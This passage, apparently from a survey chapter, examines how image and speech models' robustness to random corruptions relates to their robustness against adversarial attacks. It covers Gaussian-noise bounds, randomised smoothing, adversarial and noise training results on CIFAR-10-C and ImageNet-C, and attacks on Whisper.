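The flat boundary is an assumption, but Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for every model, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. It resembles the fact that a round field needs less fencing than any other field of the same area. In the Gaussian version, the "area" of a set of pictures is the probability that a noisy copy falls into it. Among all error sets with the same probability, a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, has the fewest noisy copies close to it.

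Let *E* be the set of pictures that the model gets wrong, μ the share of noisy copies that fall into it, and *d*(*x*, *E*) the distance from a noisy copy *x* to the nearest error. For every distance ε,

$$\mathbb{P}\big(d(x,E)\le\varepsilon\big)\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

If μ is below one half, the median distance is therefore at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 95% are within 0.40. No design or training method can avoid these limits without lowering the error rate in noise.

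The theorem applies to typical noisy copies and proves nothing about the clean picture. Suppose a model correctly labels every picture within 5.71 of the clean one and mislabels every picture beyond that. Noise at σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.54, with little variation, so only about 1% of noisy copies fall beyond 5.71 and are mislabeled. A typical noisy copy is about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean picture is 5.71 from the nearest error. In another model, a tiny pocket of errors could lie right beside the clean picture and hardly affect the error rate. For clean pictures, the evidence therefore comes from measurements of real networks.

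Ford and colleagues compared five networks with the theorem's limit. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture and ran PGD on every copy. The median distances from the noisy copies to the errors PGD found were already close to the largest that the theorem allows. Developers would therefore have to reduce the number of errors in noise to push errors much farther from noisy pictures. This matters because photographs taken in poor light are noisy before anyone attacks them.

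### Noise training and adversarial training

If the two kinds of robustness are linked, training for one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one trained adversarially and two trained on Gaussian noise. These are some of their accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, in per cent:

| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Noise training, σ up to 0.1 | Noise training, σ up to 0.4 |
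|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 74.7 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 84.6 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2 | 85.4 | 90.0 | 82.9 |
| Contrast, strongest level | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 | 18.0 |
| Fog, strongest level | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 | 24.0 |

(The average isn't the standard one. It leaves out Gaussian noise and frost and includes speckle noise and Gaussian blur.)

Two results support the link between errors in random noise and vulnerability to attacks. Adversarial training raised accuracy on shot noise by more than 23 points, although the network had not trained on random noise. Training on noise also made networks somewhat harder to attack, though less so than adversarial training did.

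The gains from adversarial training and noise training don't extend to contrast and fog. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the strongest contrast corruption from 85.7% to 55.3%, and noise training lowered it to below 20%. One plausible reason is that low contrast makes the differences between objects faint, and these networks have learnt to ignore faint differences. Ford and colleagues didn't test this. The formula covers only Gaussian noise, so it gives no reason to expect gains on fog.

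Noise training also leaves many errors in noise. A CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.15 labelled 99.9% of its noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures. With so many errors left, the formula predicts little protection against attacks. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites earlier work that agrees, in which a method based on random perturbations improved average accuracy but left worst-case robustness near zero.

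### Noise as a check on defences

Many published defences against attacks have turned out not to work. Some disrupted the gradient that an attack follows, so the attack failed even though the model still misclassified some nearby inputs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed this in 2018 for a series of defences. Ford and colleagues then tested several of these on ImageNet pictures with Gaussian noise. The defences included JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, noise removal, and random resizing and padding. None improved accuracy on these pictures.

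Ford and colleagues therefore propose checking new defences by measuring their accuracy in random noise. The check doesn't use gradients, so a defence can't pass it by disrupting them, and it takes far less work than a thorough attack. If a developer claims that a defence moves errors farther from the original input but accuracy in noise hasn't changed, there is reason to doubt the claim.

However, the check can be wrong in both directions. The MNIST network would fail it despite resisting small changes, and a network trained on noise could pass it and still be easy to attack. Failing it is a good reason to look harder at a defence, but the check can't replace testing with a strong attack.

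### Turning accuracy in noise into a guarantee

Randomised smoothing uses accuracy in noise to prove that no small change can alter an answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier *f* and build a new one, *g*, which takes a vote. It adds fresh Gaussian noise to many copies of the picture, runs *f* on each and returns the most common label:

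$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose *f* gives the label "bicycle" to at least a share *p* of the noisy copies, with *p* above one half. An attacker who moves the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Cohen and colleagues prove that "bicycle" loses the most votes if *f* has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even then, its share is still

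$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as the change is shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

This is the distance formula again, with μ = 1 − *p*. Ford and colleagues had to assume a flat boundary to apply the formula to a clean picture. For the vote, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the result holds whatever the shape of *f*'s boundary.

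For example, if *f* labels 99% of noisy copies "bicycle" at σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. An attacker who changes the picture by 0.50 can reduce the share of "bicycle" votes to no less than 63%, so "bicycle" still wins.

The guarantee covers only *g*. The original classifier *f* could mislabel the clean picture, or one almost identical to it, and the vote would hardly change because such points make up almost none of the noisy copies. A company that certifies *g* but runs *f* in its product to save time has no guarantee. The exception is a two-class classifier with a flat boundary, for which Cohen and colleagues show that *f* and *g* always agree.

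Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of a picture to find the likely label and another 100,000 to set a lower limit on *p*, with at most a 0.1% chance that the guarantee for that picture is false. If the lower limit isn't above one half, the method gives no answer. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit is 99.993%, which limits the radius to 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25.

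These ImageNet results come from a sample of 500 pictures. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that get the correct label and a guarantee of at least the stated radius.

| Radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A change of length 1.0 can alter 1,000 colour values by 8 steps each. Larger radii need stronger noise, which hides more of the picture and lowers accuracy. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71% by using an image-generating model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it.

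Noise at σ = 0.25 is about as strong as severity 4 in ImageNet-C, but a tester can't work out a guarantee from an ImageNet-C score. The benchmark has one noisy copy of each picture per severity, while the guarantee needs thousands of noisy copies of each picture. ImageNet-C also clips the noisy pixel values and compresses the pictures, which the proof doesn't cover.

Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a method nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing. *LipNeXt* (2026) presents a rival method that does not use sampling, and argues that even a small chance of a false guarantee is unacceptable where security is critical. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out a more basic difficulty with models that answer in text. Smoothing was designed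 for classifiers and relies on a vote among a fixed set of labels, but two correct sentences may differ in every word.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a guarantee shows only that small changes to a picture won't change its label, not that the label is correct. A classifier that calls everything a bicycle would get a guarantee for every picture. If an attacker has already altered a picture enough to change its label, the wrong label can get a guarantee too. Guarantees usually don't cover rotations and shifts, because turning a picture by a few degrees changes many pixel values by large amounts.

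### What repeated random tries do

Without any knowledge of the model, someone can still find errors by trying often enough. If each try fails independently with probability μ, the chance of at least one failure in *n* tries is

$$1-(1-\mu)^n$$

If a model fails on 1% of noisy inputs, the chance of at least one failure in 300 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. At a failure rate of 0.1%, reaching the same chance takes about 3,000 tries. A model that is 99% accurate in noise can therefore be a poor choice for a service where users can upload as many versions of a picture as they like.

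If a tester tries 300 noisy copies of one picture and sees no errors, she can be 95% confident only that the error rate for that picture is below 1%. If the boundary is flat and σ is 0.1, an error could still be just 0.23 away from the picture.

Errors found this way each contain the full amount of noise, but they can be used to find subtler ones. For one CIFAR-10 picture, Ford and colleagues averaged a large number of noisy copies that the network had mislabelled. Most of the noise cancelled out, leaving the part that the errors had in common, which pointed towards the decision boundary. The average was only 0.33 from the clean picture, compared with about 2.8 for a typical noisy copy, and the network still mislabelled it. PGD found a closer error, at 0.12, but averaging needed only random noise and the network's predicted labels.

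The 95% figure depends on the tries being independent and on every picture having the same failure rate. These are common ways for that to go wrong:

- The tries repeat the same input. Most classifiers give the same answer to the same file every time, so uploading it 300 times counts as one try.
- The errors are concentrated in a few pictures. If a model always fails on 1% of pictures and never on the rest, its average failure rate is 1%, but 300 tries on a randomly chosen picture still have only a 1% chance of producing a failure.
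- The tries share a cause. Dirt on a lens affects every frame of a video in the same way, so 300 frames may all succeed or all fail.
- The person learns from each answer. Someone who keeps the changes that lower the model's confidence and drops the others is searching, and may need far fewer than 300 tries.

In real networks, failure rates fall between being equal for all pictures and being concentrated in a few. Ford and colleagues measured the error rate on noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture, using a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1. About 40% of the pictures had an error rate of at least one in 1,000, so the errors were spread over many pictures, though far from evenly. When failure rates vary between pictures, an estimate based on the average rate is always too high for a randomly chosen picture. A tester can avoid this by making many noisy copies of each picture and calculating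 the chance of a failure for each picture separately.

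## Experiments that measure corruption and attack robustness together

The distance formula that Ford and colleagues used covers only Gaussian noise. Several groups tested the same networks on both corruptions and attacks to find out how far the link between the two extends. Their conclusions conflict, partly because they asked different questions: whether training against attacks helps a network handle corruptions, whether training on corruptions makes it harder to attack, and whether the models that do best on one test also do best on the other.

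### Training against attacks, tested on corruptions

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked pictures, has this goal:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's adjustable parameters, and *L* is the loss, a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse. The inner part is the attack, which searches for the most harmful change δ no larger than ε. The attack that needs the least computation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every colour value up or down by ε in a single step. PGD, the attack that Ford and colleagues used, takes many smaller steps and usually finds a more harmful change.

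Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, trained ResNet-18 networks to classify ImageNet photographs as birds, dogs, insects, primates or fish. They trained one network normally and four others on adversarial images made with FGSM, PGD or a variant of one of them that pushes the network towards the label to which it assigns the lowest probability.

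They started with 17 candidate corruptions and removed two, including JPEG compression, because these hardly affected the ordinary network. They also kept only one kind of noise and one kind of blur, since a network trained on one kind did nearly as well on the others. The score is the accuracy on damaged pictures divided by the accuracy on clean ones:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | PGD training |
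|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Interference pattern | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Upside down | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Part of the picture hidden | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Colour change | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Shift | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Lower contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The other three attack-trained networks had means of 0.84 or 0.85. PGD training greatly improved the scores for noise and blur and lowered those for contrast, shifts and brightness, and these changes happened to cancel out in the mean. The separate scores therefore don't support Laugros and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial robustness and robustness to common corruptions are independent. If they were, PGD training would have left each score about where it was.

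A different list of corruptions would have given a different answer. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur. If the noise score counted three times and the blur score four times, the mean would be 0.83 for the ordinary network and 0.88 for the PGD-trained one, and the same experiment would seem to show that adversarial training helps. (This assumes that the other kinds of noise and blur behave like the two tested.)

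Dividing by clean accuracy can also hide a drop in accuracy on damaged pictures. The ordinary network labelled 83% of clean pictures correctly, but the paper doesn't give this figure for the attack-trained networks. If PGD training had lowered clean accuracy to 75%, the same score of 0.85 would mean 64% accuracy on damaged pictures instead of 71%.

On the full ImageNet-C, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found a clear loss. They tested networks that other groups had trained:

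| Network | Average | Fog | Contrast | Defocus blur | Snow | Pixelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 39.2% | 45.8% | 39.1% | 38.7% | 32.5% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 29.1% | 5.8% | 7.8% | 21.4% | 24.4% | 53.4% |
| ResNet-152, ordinary | 45.0% | 49.1% | 42.8% | 45.1% | 38.7% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-152, adversarial training | 35.0% | 4.6% | 9.3% | 22.1% | 42.0% | 54.1% |

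The adversarially trained ResNet-152 also had an extra layer for removing noise, so its training isn't the only difference. For the ResNet-50, much of the loss was already present on clean pictures, where adversarial training had lowered accuracy from about 75% to 60.5%. Corruption lowered its accuracy by another 31 points, compared with 36 for the ordinary network, so it lost fewer points but was still less accurate on corrupted pictures. Accuracy on corrupted pictures is what matters when choosing a network for foggy roads, and 5.8% in fog is too low to be useful.

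### How strong the training attack should be

Rusak and colleagues took the attack-trained networks as they found them. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, point out that their developers had chosen the size of the training attack for other purposes. They trained their own ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with attacks of different sizes and tested them on CIFAR-10-C:

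| Training | Largest change to any colour value | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 74.5% |
| Adversarial, weak attack | 1/255 | 82.7% |
| Adversarial, usual attack | 8/255 | 73.8% |

Adversarial training with the usual attack size appears to slightly reduce accuracy on corrupted pictures, but training with an attack one eighth as large raises it by eight points. Kireev and colleagues explain that stronger training attacks lower clean accuracy, and accuracy on corrupted pictures falls with it. The weak attack lowered clean accuracy only from 95.1% to 93.3%.

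This resolves part of the disagreement, but the best network for corruptions still isn't the best one for withstanding attacks. A developer who wants protection against changes of 8/255 has to train with attacks of about that size and would lose nearly nine points on CIFAR-10-C.

The norm used to measure an attack's size also matters. The ℓ∞ norm limits the change to each value separately, while the ℓ2 norm limits the total length of the change, so an attack can concentrate on a few pixels. Kireev and colleagues trained with an ℓ2 limit of 0.1. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, a change of that length would move each value by less than half a step on the 0–255 scale. This training gave 83.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, slightly more than the best ℓ∞ training. It raised accuracy in all four groups of corruptions, although accuracy fell on fog and contrast.

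The corruptions are at least ten times as large as 0.1, so it is surprising that such weak attacks help. Kireev and colleagues suggest a mechanism like the one Ford and colleagues describe for Gaussian noise, in which moving the nearest errors away also moves the average error away, though they acknowledge that a mixture of blur, snow and compression is more complicated.

Adversarial training barely improves accuracy on larger corrupted pictures. On 100 classes of ImageNet, accuracy on corrupted pictures rose from 47.5% to 47.7% with ℓ∞ training and to 48.4% with ℓ2 training, while AugMix, an ordinary augmentation method, reached 52.3%. The paper calls adversarial training a strong baseline on both datasets, which is fair for CIFAR-10 but generous for ImageNet. It also says that adversarial training makes a network's confidence more accurate. This held on CIFAR-10, but on the ImageNet pictures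 ℓ∞ training increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 10.0% to 12.4%.

Kireev and colleagues chose the size of each attack based on results on the 15 test corruptions, which could have inflated the scores. To check for this, they repeated the selection using the separate validation corruptions and got the same results.

They then developed a method that adds adversarial changes to both the picture and several of the network's layers. Used alone, it scored 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 48.8% on the ImageNet pictures. It was more useful when combined with other methods. Adding it to the strongest version of AugMix raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10-C and from 59.3% to 61.1% on the ImageNet pictures, so weak adversarial training can add a little to good augmentation.

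### Why fog and contrast get worse

Four of these experiments, including Ford and colleagues', found that adversarial training makes models worse on low-contrast images, and all three that tested fog found the same for foggy images. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain this in terms of frequencies. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad, gradual changes, such as a sky that gets paler towards the horizon, and high frequencies carry fine detail, such as fur.

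Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. Gaussian noise has equal energy at all of them, so compared with a photograph it is mostly fine detail. Fog and low contrast mainly change the broad patterns. To measure the difference, Yin and colleagues subtract the clean picture *x* from the corrupted one *C*(*x*) and apply a filter *H* that keeps only the high frequencies:

$$\text{high-frequency share}=\frac{\lVert H(C(x)-x)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(x)-x\rVert^2}$$

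One hypothesis is that noise training and adversarial training both make a network ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns. The network would then perform better when fine detail is unreliable, but worse when broad patterns are unreliable.

Several tests on CIFAR-10 compared an ordinary network with two specially trained ones. When a single wave pattern was added to each picture, the ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The specially trained networks were much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest. When noise was confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the other two.

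In the most direct test of the suspected cause, Yin and colleagues trained a network behind a filter that removes fine detail, with no noise or attacks in its training. The filter raised accuracy from 56.8% to 87.7% on frosted-glass blur but lowered it from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast. Removing fine detail therefore produces much the same pattern of gains and losses as training against attacks.

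Frequencies don't fully explain robustness, though, because training on noise with the same frequencies as a corruption can make a network worse at handling that corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average frequencies as fog, and accuracy on the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore fine detail but can't ignore broad patterns, which contain most of the useful information in a photograph. The frequency explanation is therefore more reliable for noise and blur than for fog.

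### One set of results, two verdicts

The choice of score can also reverse the conclusion. These are some of the accuracies that Yin and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10-C, in per cent, with the mean Corruption Error (mCE) calculated against the ordinary network instead of AlexNet:

| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Fog | Brightness | Average over corruptions | mCE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
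| Ordinary | 96.3 | 67.7 | 90.0 | 94.9 | 77.3 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.7 | 92.3 | 71.9 | 92.4 | 82.9 | 98 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 82.8 | 72.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 108 |
| AutoAugment | 96.9 | 78.3 | 94.6 | 96.4 | 86.1 | 64 |

(The average covers the same non-standard list of corruptions that Ford and colleagues used.)

Adversarial training raised average accuracy by almost four points, but its mCE is eight points worse than that of ordinary training because mCE gives extra weight to corruptions that are easy for the baseline. On brightness, the ordinary network mislabels 5.1% of pictures and the adversarially trained one 13.0%, which gives a Corruption Error of 255. On shot noise, the rates are 32.3% and 17.3%, which gives 53. Brightness and fog alone account for the higher mCE. Without them, the adversarially trained network's mCE would be 84, compared with 100 for the ordinary network.

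AutoAugment, a mixture of ordinary image edits, did best on both scores. Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast edits so that the network wouldn't train on corruptions used in the test. AutoAugment did worse than ordinary training only on pixelation. The trade-off between robustness to noise and robustness to fog is therefore avoidable, but the experiment didn't test whether AutoAugment makes a network harder to attack.

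### Training on corruptions, tested with attacks

Laugros and colleagues also trained a network on all ten of their corruptions. Its mean score on them rose from 0.85 to 0.97. They then attacked it with full access to its internals:

| Training | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| All ten corruptions | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| PGD attacks | 0.47 | 0.42 |

Training on corruptions gave practically no protection against attacks. It didn't help against PGD attacks built on a separate VGG network either, where the ordinary and corruption-trained networks both scored 0.73.

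Rusak and colleagues did find that training with noise improved robustness to attacks. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with strong Gaussian noise added to half of the images. Its accuracy rose from 18.1% to 28.1% under a PGD attack and from 41.1% to 49.0% under an ℓ2 attack.

The two results are compatible because the attacks differ greatly in size. Rusak and colleagues allowed each colour value to change by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The attacks in the other experiment were 5 to 50 times as large. Noise training seems to move the nearest errors slightly farther from the original image, which makes a measurable difference only against tiny attacks. The difference disappears when an attack is strong enough to reduce every network's accuracy to nearly zero.

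A change of a quarter of a step would also be lost when the attacked picture was saved, because an ordinary image file rounds each value to a whole step. The benefit is therefore evidence about the network's geometry, but it gives no practical protection to a website that accepts uploads. Rusak and colleagues claim only that their training did not make the network easier to attack.

Their noise training handled corruptions much better than earlier attempts. It raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4%. When the test excluded noise corruptions, which resemble the training, accuracy still rose from 42.3% to 47.1%.

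One reason may be that they left half of the training pictures clean. Kireev and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network trained with noise on every picture becomes specialised in one strength of noise. Gaussian noise of a given strength varies little in L2 norm, so the network is never trained on weaker noise. When they trained a network with noise at a standard deviation of 0.05, its loss was lowest near 0.05 and higher for weaker and stronger noise. Keeping half of the pictures clean raised the best accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%. On the ImageNet pictures, it raised accuracy from 46.7% to 55.2%, and noise on every picture was slightly worse than no noise.

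### Corruptions optimised against the model

Some noise falls between random damage and a change computed for one picture. Rusak and colleagues trained a small network to generate the noise that most disrupts a classifier's predictions. The network takes only random numbers as input, not the photograph, and generates noise for each pixel independently. Training can therefore shape the kind of noise it produces, but the network can't target the places where a particular picture is vulnerable.

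They measured how long the noise had to be before the classifier mislabelled a typical picture, and then trained a classifier and a generator against each other. Larger values mean a more robust network:

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Length needed, Gaussian noise | Length needed, optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.0 | 15.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 74.8 | 31.8 |
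| Optimised noise | 76.0% | 136.7 | 95.4 |

Optimised noise can make the ordinary network misclassify images at less than half the length of Gaussian noise. Training against optimised noise made the network six times as resistant to it, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. During training, the generator was regularly replaced with a new one, and noise from earlier generators was reused so that the classifier stayed robust to old kinds of noise while learning to handle new ones.

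The benefit didn't extend to attacks tailored to each picture. Under the tiny PGD attack, this network was 28.6% accurate, compared with 28.1% for the one trained on Gaussian noise. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C was also only slightly higher, at 51.1% compared with 49.4%. A network can therefore withstand the worst kind of noise and still be vulnerable to a pattern chosen to fool it on a particular picture.

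In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann and colleagues apply the same idea to weather by letting an attacker adjust the random numbers behind a fog or snow pattern to make the classifier fail. The result still looks like weather, but it is an adversarial example. A fair comparison of random and optimised fog should keep the thickness the same and change only how the pattern is chosen, as in the rotation experiment that compared random angles with the worst angle on a grid.

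An attacker may not need access to the model's internals. Yin and colleagues added a single strong wave pattern to every ImageNet picture and found patterns that reduced accuracy below 10%, although people could still recognise the objects. With a few extra queries to the model, they brought accuracy below 30% using weaker patterns.

They also found that the changes PGD makes to an image are mostly broad patterns when the network is adversarially trained, but contain more fine detail than photographs do when the network is ordinary. Several developers had therefore hoped that JPEG compression would remove the changes. But an ordinary network is vulnerable at nearly every frequency, so an attacker can get around a defence that removes only fine detail by using other frequencies.

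### A broken defence that steadied the answers

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed a defence that became an odd case in this debate. Logits are the raw scores from which a network calculates the probability of each label. The defence trains the network to give a clean picture and its attacked copy similar logits:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,D\big(f(\theta,x),\,f(\theta,x+\delta^*)\big)\Big]$$

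The first term rewards correct answers on clean pictures. The second penalises the distance *D* between the two sets of logits, where δ* is the attack and λ is the penalty's weight. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under attacks that change each pixel value by up to 16/255 and aim for a particular wrong label, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training.

A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reduced the accuracy to 0.6%. Their attack produced its target wrong label 98.6% of the time. They used PGD, as the original evaluation had, but ran it for up to 1,000 steps instead of 20. Accuracy had already fallen considerably at 100 steps. They found that the defence sometimes makes the loss around a picture bumpier, which slows the search for errors without removing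 them. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from different, unreleased networks.

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a publicly available network with logit pairing on Tiny ImageNet-P, the small-image version of their consistency test. Its answers changed 41% less often than those of an ordinary network, and the order of its five most likely labels was 40% more stable. The improvement extended to noise, blur, weather and digital changes, although the defence was not designed for any of them.

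Both findings can be true. Logit pairing trains a network to give similar answers to similar pictures. A small random change seldom lands on one of the remaining errors, but an attacker who searches for 1,000 steps does find them. The evidence that a broken defence still helps is weaker than it sounds, though, because nobody in these papers measured corruption and attack robustness on the same network. Engstrom and colleagues attacked the full-sized ImageNet networks, not the one for small pictures.

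Rusak and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Dietterich's result as contradicting their own finding that adversarial training lowers accuracy on ImageNet-C. They describe the result as an improvement on Tiny ImageNet-C, which tests accuracy on heavily corrupted images. But Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how consistent a model's answers are when images change slightly, so the two findings don't conflict.

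### Whether the two tests rank models alike

The four ResNet-50 networks that Rusak and colleagues put through both tests show how much a ranking depends on which models are in it:

| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Accuracy under a tiny PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 49.4% | 28.1% |
| Optimised noise | 51.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial | 29.1% | 58.5% |

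The two tests rank the first three networks in the same order. Adding the last network reduces the rank agreement to zero, because the tests then put three of the six pairs in the same order and three in opposite orders. Researchers who compared only models with different augmentations could therefore conclude that a corruption test predicts resistance to attack, but could conclude that it doesn't if they also included adversarially trained models.

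The size of the training attack can have a similar effect within one family of networks. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Kireev and colleagues, training on weak attacks improved corruption accuracy over ordinary training, but training on strong attacks lost all of the improvement. The two kinds of robustness would therefore appear to rise together among networks trained on weak attacks, but to move in opposite directions among those trained on strong attacks.

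RobustBench, a public collection of leaderboards, ranks models separately for attacks and for corruptions. A high rank on one leaderboard is no evidence of a high rank on the other, so a tester who needs both kinds of robustness has to run both tests on the same copy of the model. Even if the two rankings agree, the reason may be a third factor such as model size. Among most of the segmentation networks (which label every pixel of an image) in *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), those with more parameters tended to do somewhat better on corruptions. If size also helped against attacks, the rankings would agree even though neither kind of robustness caused the other.

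### Newer models

The experiments above used image networks from 2015 to 2018, and their accuracies are now outdated. Recent studies often include both tests but rarely set them up to answer the three questions. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) compares adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10-C. Its method beat plain adversarial training by 0.57% on average. This helps a developer choose between two kinds of adversarial training, but it can't show whether adversarial training helps on corrupted images, because every network compared was trained that way. The average also covers 19 corruptions instead of the standard 15.

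*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) extends both tests to models that describe pictures and answer questions about them. It attacks LLaVA, an open vision-language model, fitted with different attack-resistant image encoders, and also tests such models on corruptions at five severities. Two encoders from the AdvXL family did better than the other robust encoders on every type of corruption and at every severity. This suggests that a developer who needs an attack-resistant encoder can choose one without giving up as much performance on corruptions as the older ImageNet results imply. The comparison covers only robust encoders, so a tester would need to run an ordinary encoder through the same corruptions to learn how much performance is lost by making an encoder attack-resistant.

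*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) has a design that other studies could copy. It tests every model on clean medical images, on images with five kinds of corruption at three severities, and under FGSM and PGD attacks at four perturbation sizes from 1/255 to 8/255. It repeats everything with five random seeds on seven datasets, which makes it easier to tell a real difference from a lucky training run.

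The way it summarises results could mislead, however. It averages accuracy over the four attack sizes, so a model that withstands attacks of size 1/255 but collapses at 8/255 could get the same score as one that declines slowly. It also averages each model's rank across the seven datasets, which treats a lead of 0.1 points like a lead of 20. Its PGD attack takes only ten steps, so, given the experience with logit pairing, a tester should also run a much longer attack on at least the best-scoring models to check that their accuracy doesn't keep falling.

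### Speech: Whisper in noise and under attack

In speech recognition, Whisper is the clearest example of a model that tolerates noise but remains vulnerable to attacks. Olivier and Raj showed this in *There Is More Than One Kind of Robustness* (2022) by computing changes to recordings that greatly increased Whisper's errors or made it transcribe a sentence chosen by the attacker. The changes were very quiet, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 to 45 dB.

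In Speech Robust Bench, background noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB did Whisper large-v2 little harm, even though it has a thousand times the power of an adversarial change at 40 dB. The harm from an attack therefore depends far more on how the attacker shapes the sound than on how loud it is.

Olivier and Raj also attacked Whisper's language detection. If Whisper detects the wrong language, the transcript is likely to be wrong too, so a small change to the audio can do a lot of damage. Adding café noise at several levels would be a poor way to find this weakness, because random noise isn't chosen to push the model towards a particular wrong language.

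The attacks rely on access to Whisper's internals, which are public. An attacker who can only send recordings to a company's private recogniser would find this harder, and an attack played through a loudspeaker would also have to work despite the room's echo. A company that uses Whisper for voice commands, where someone might gain from a false transcript, needs a separate attack test.
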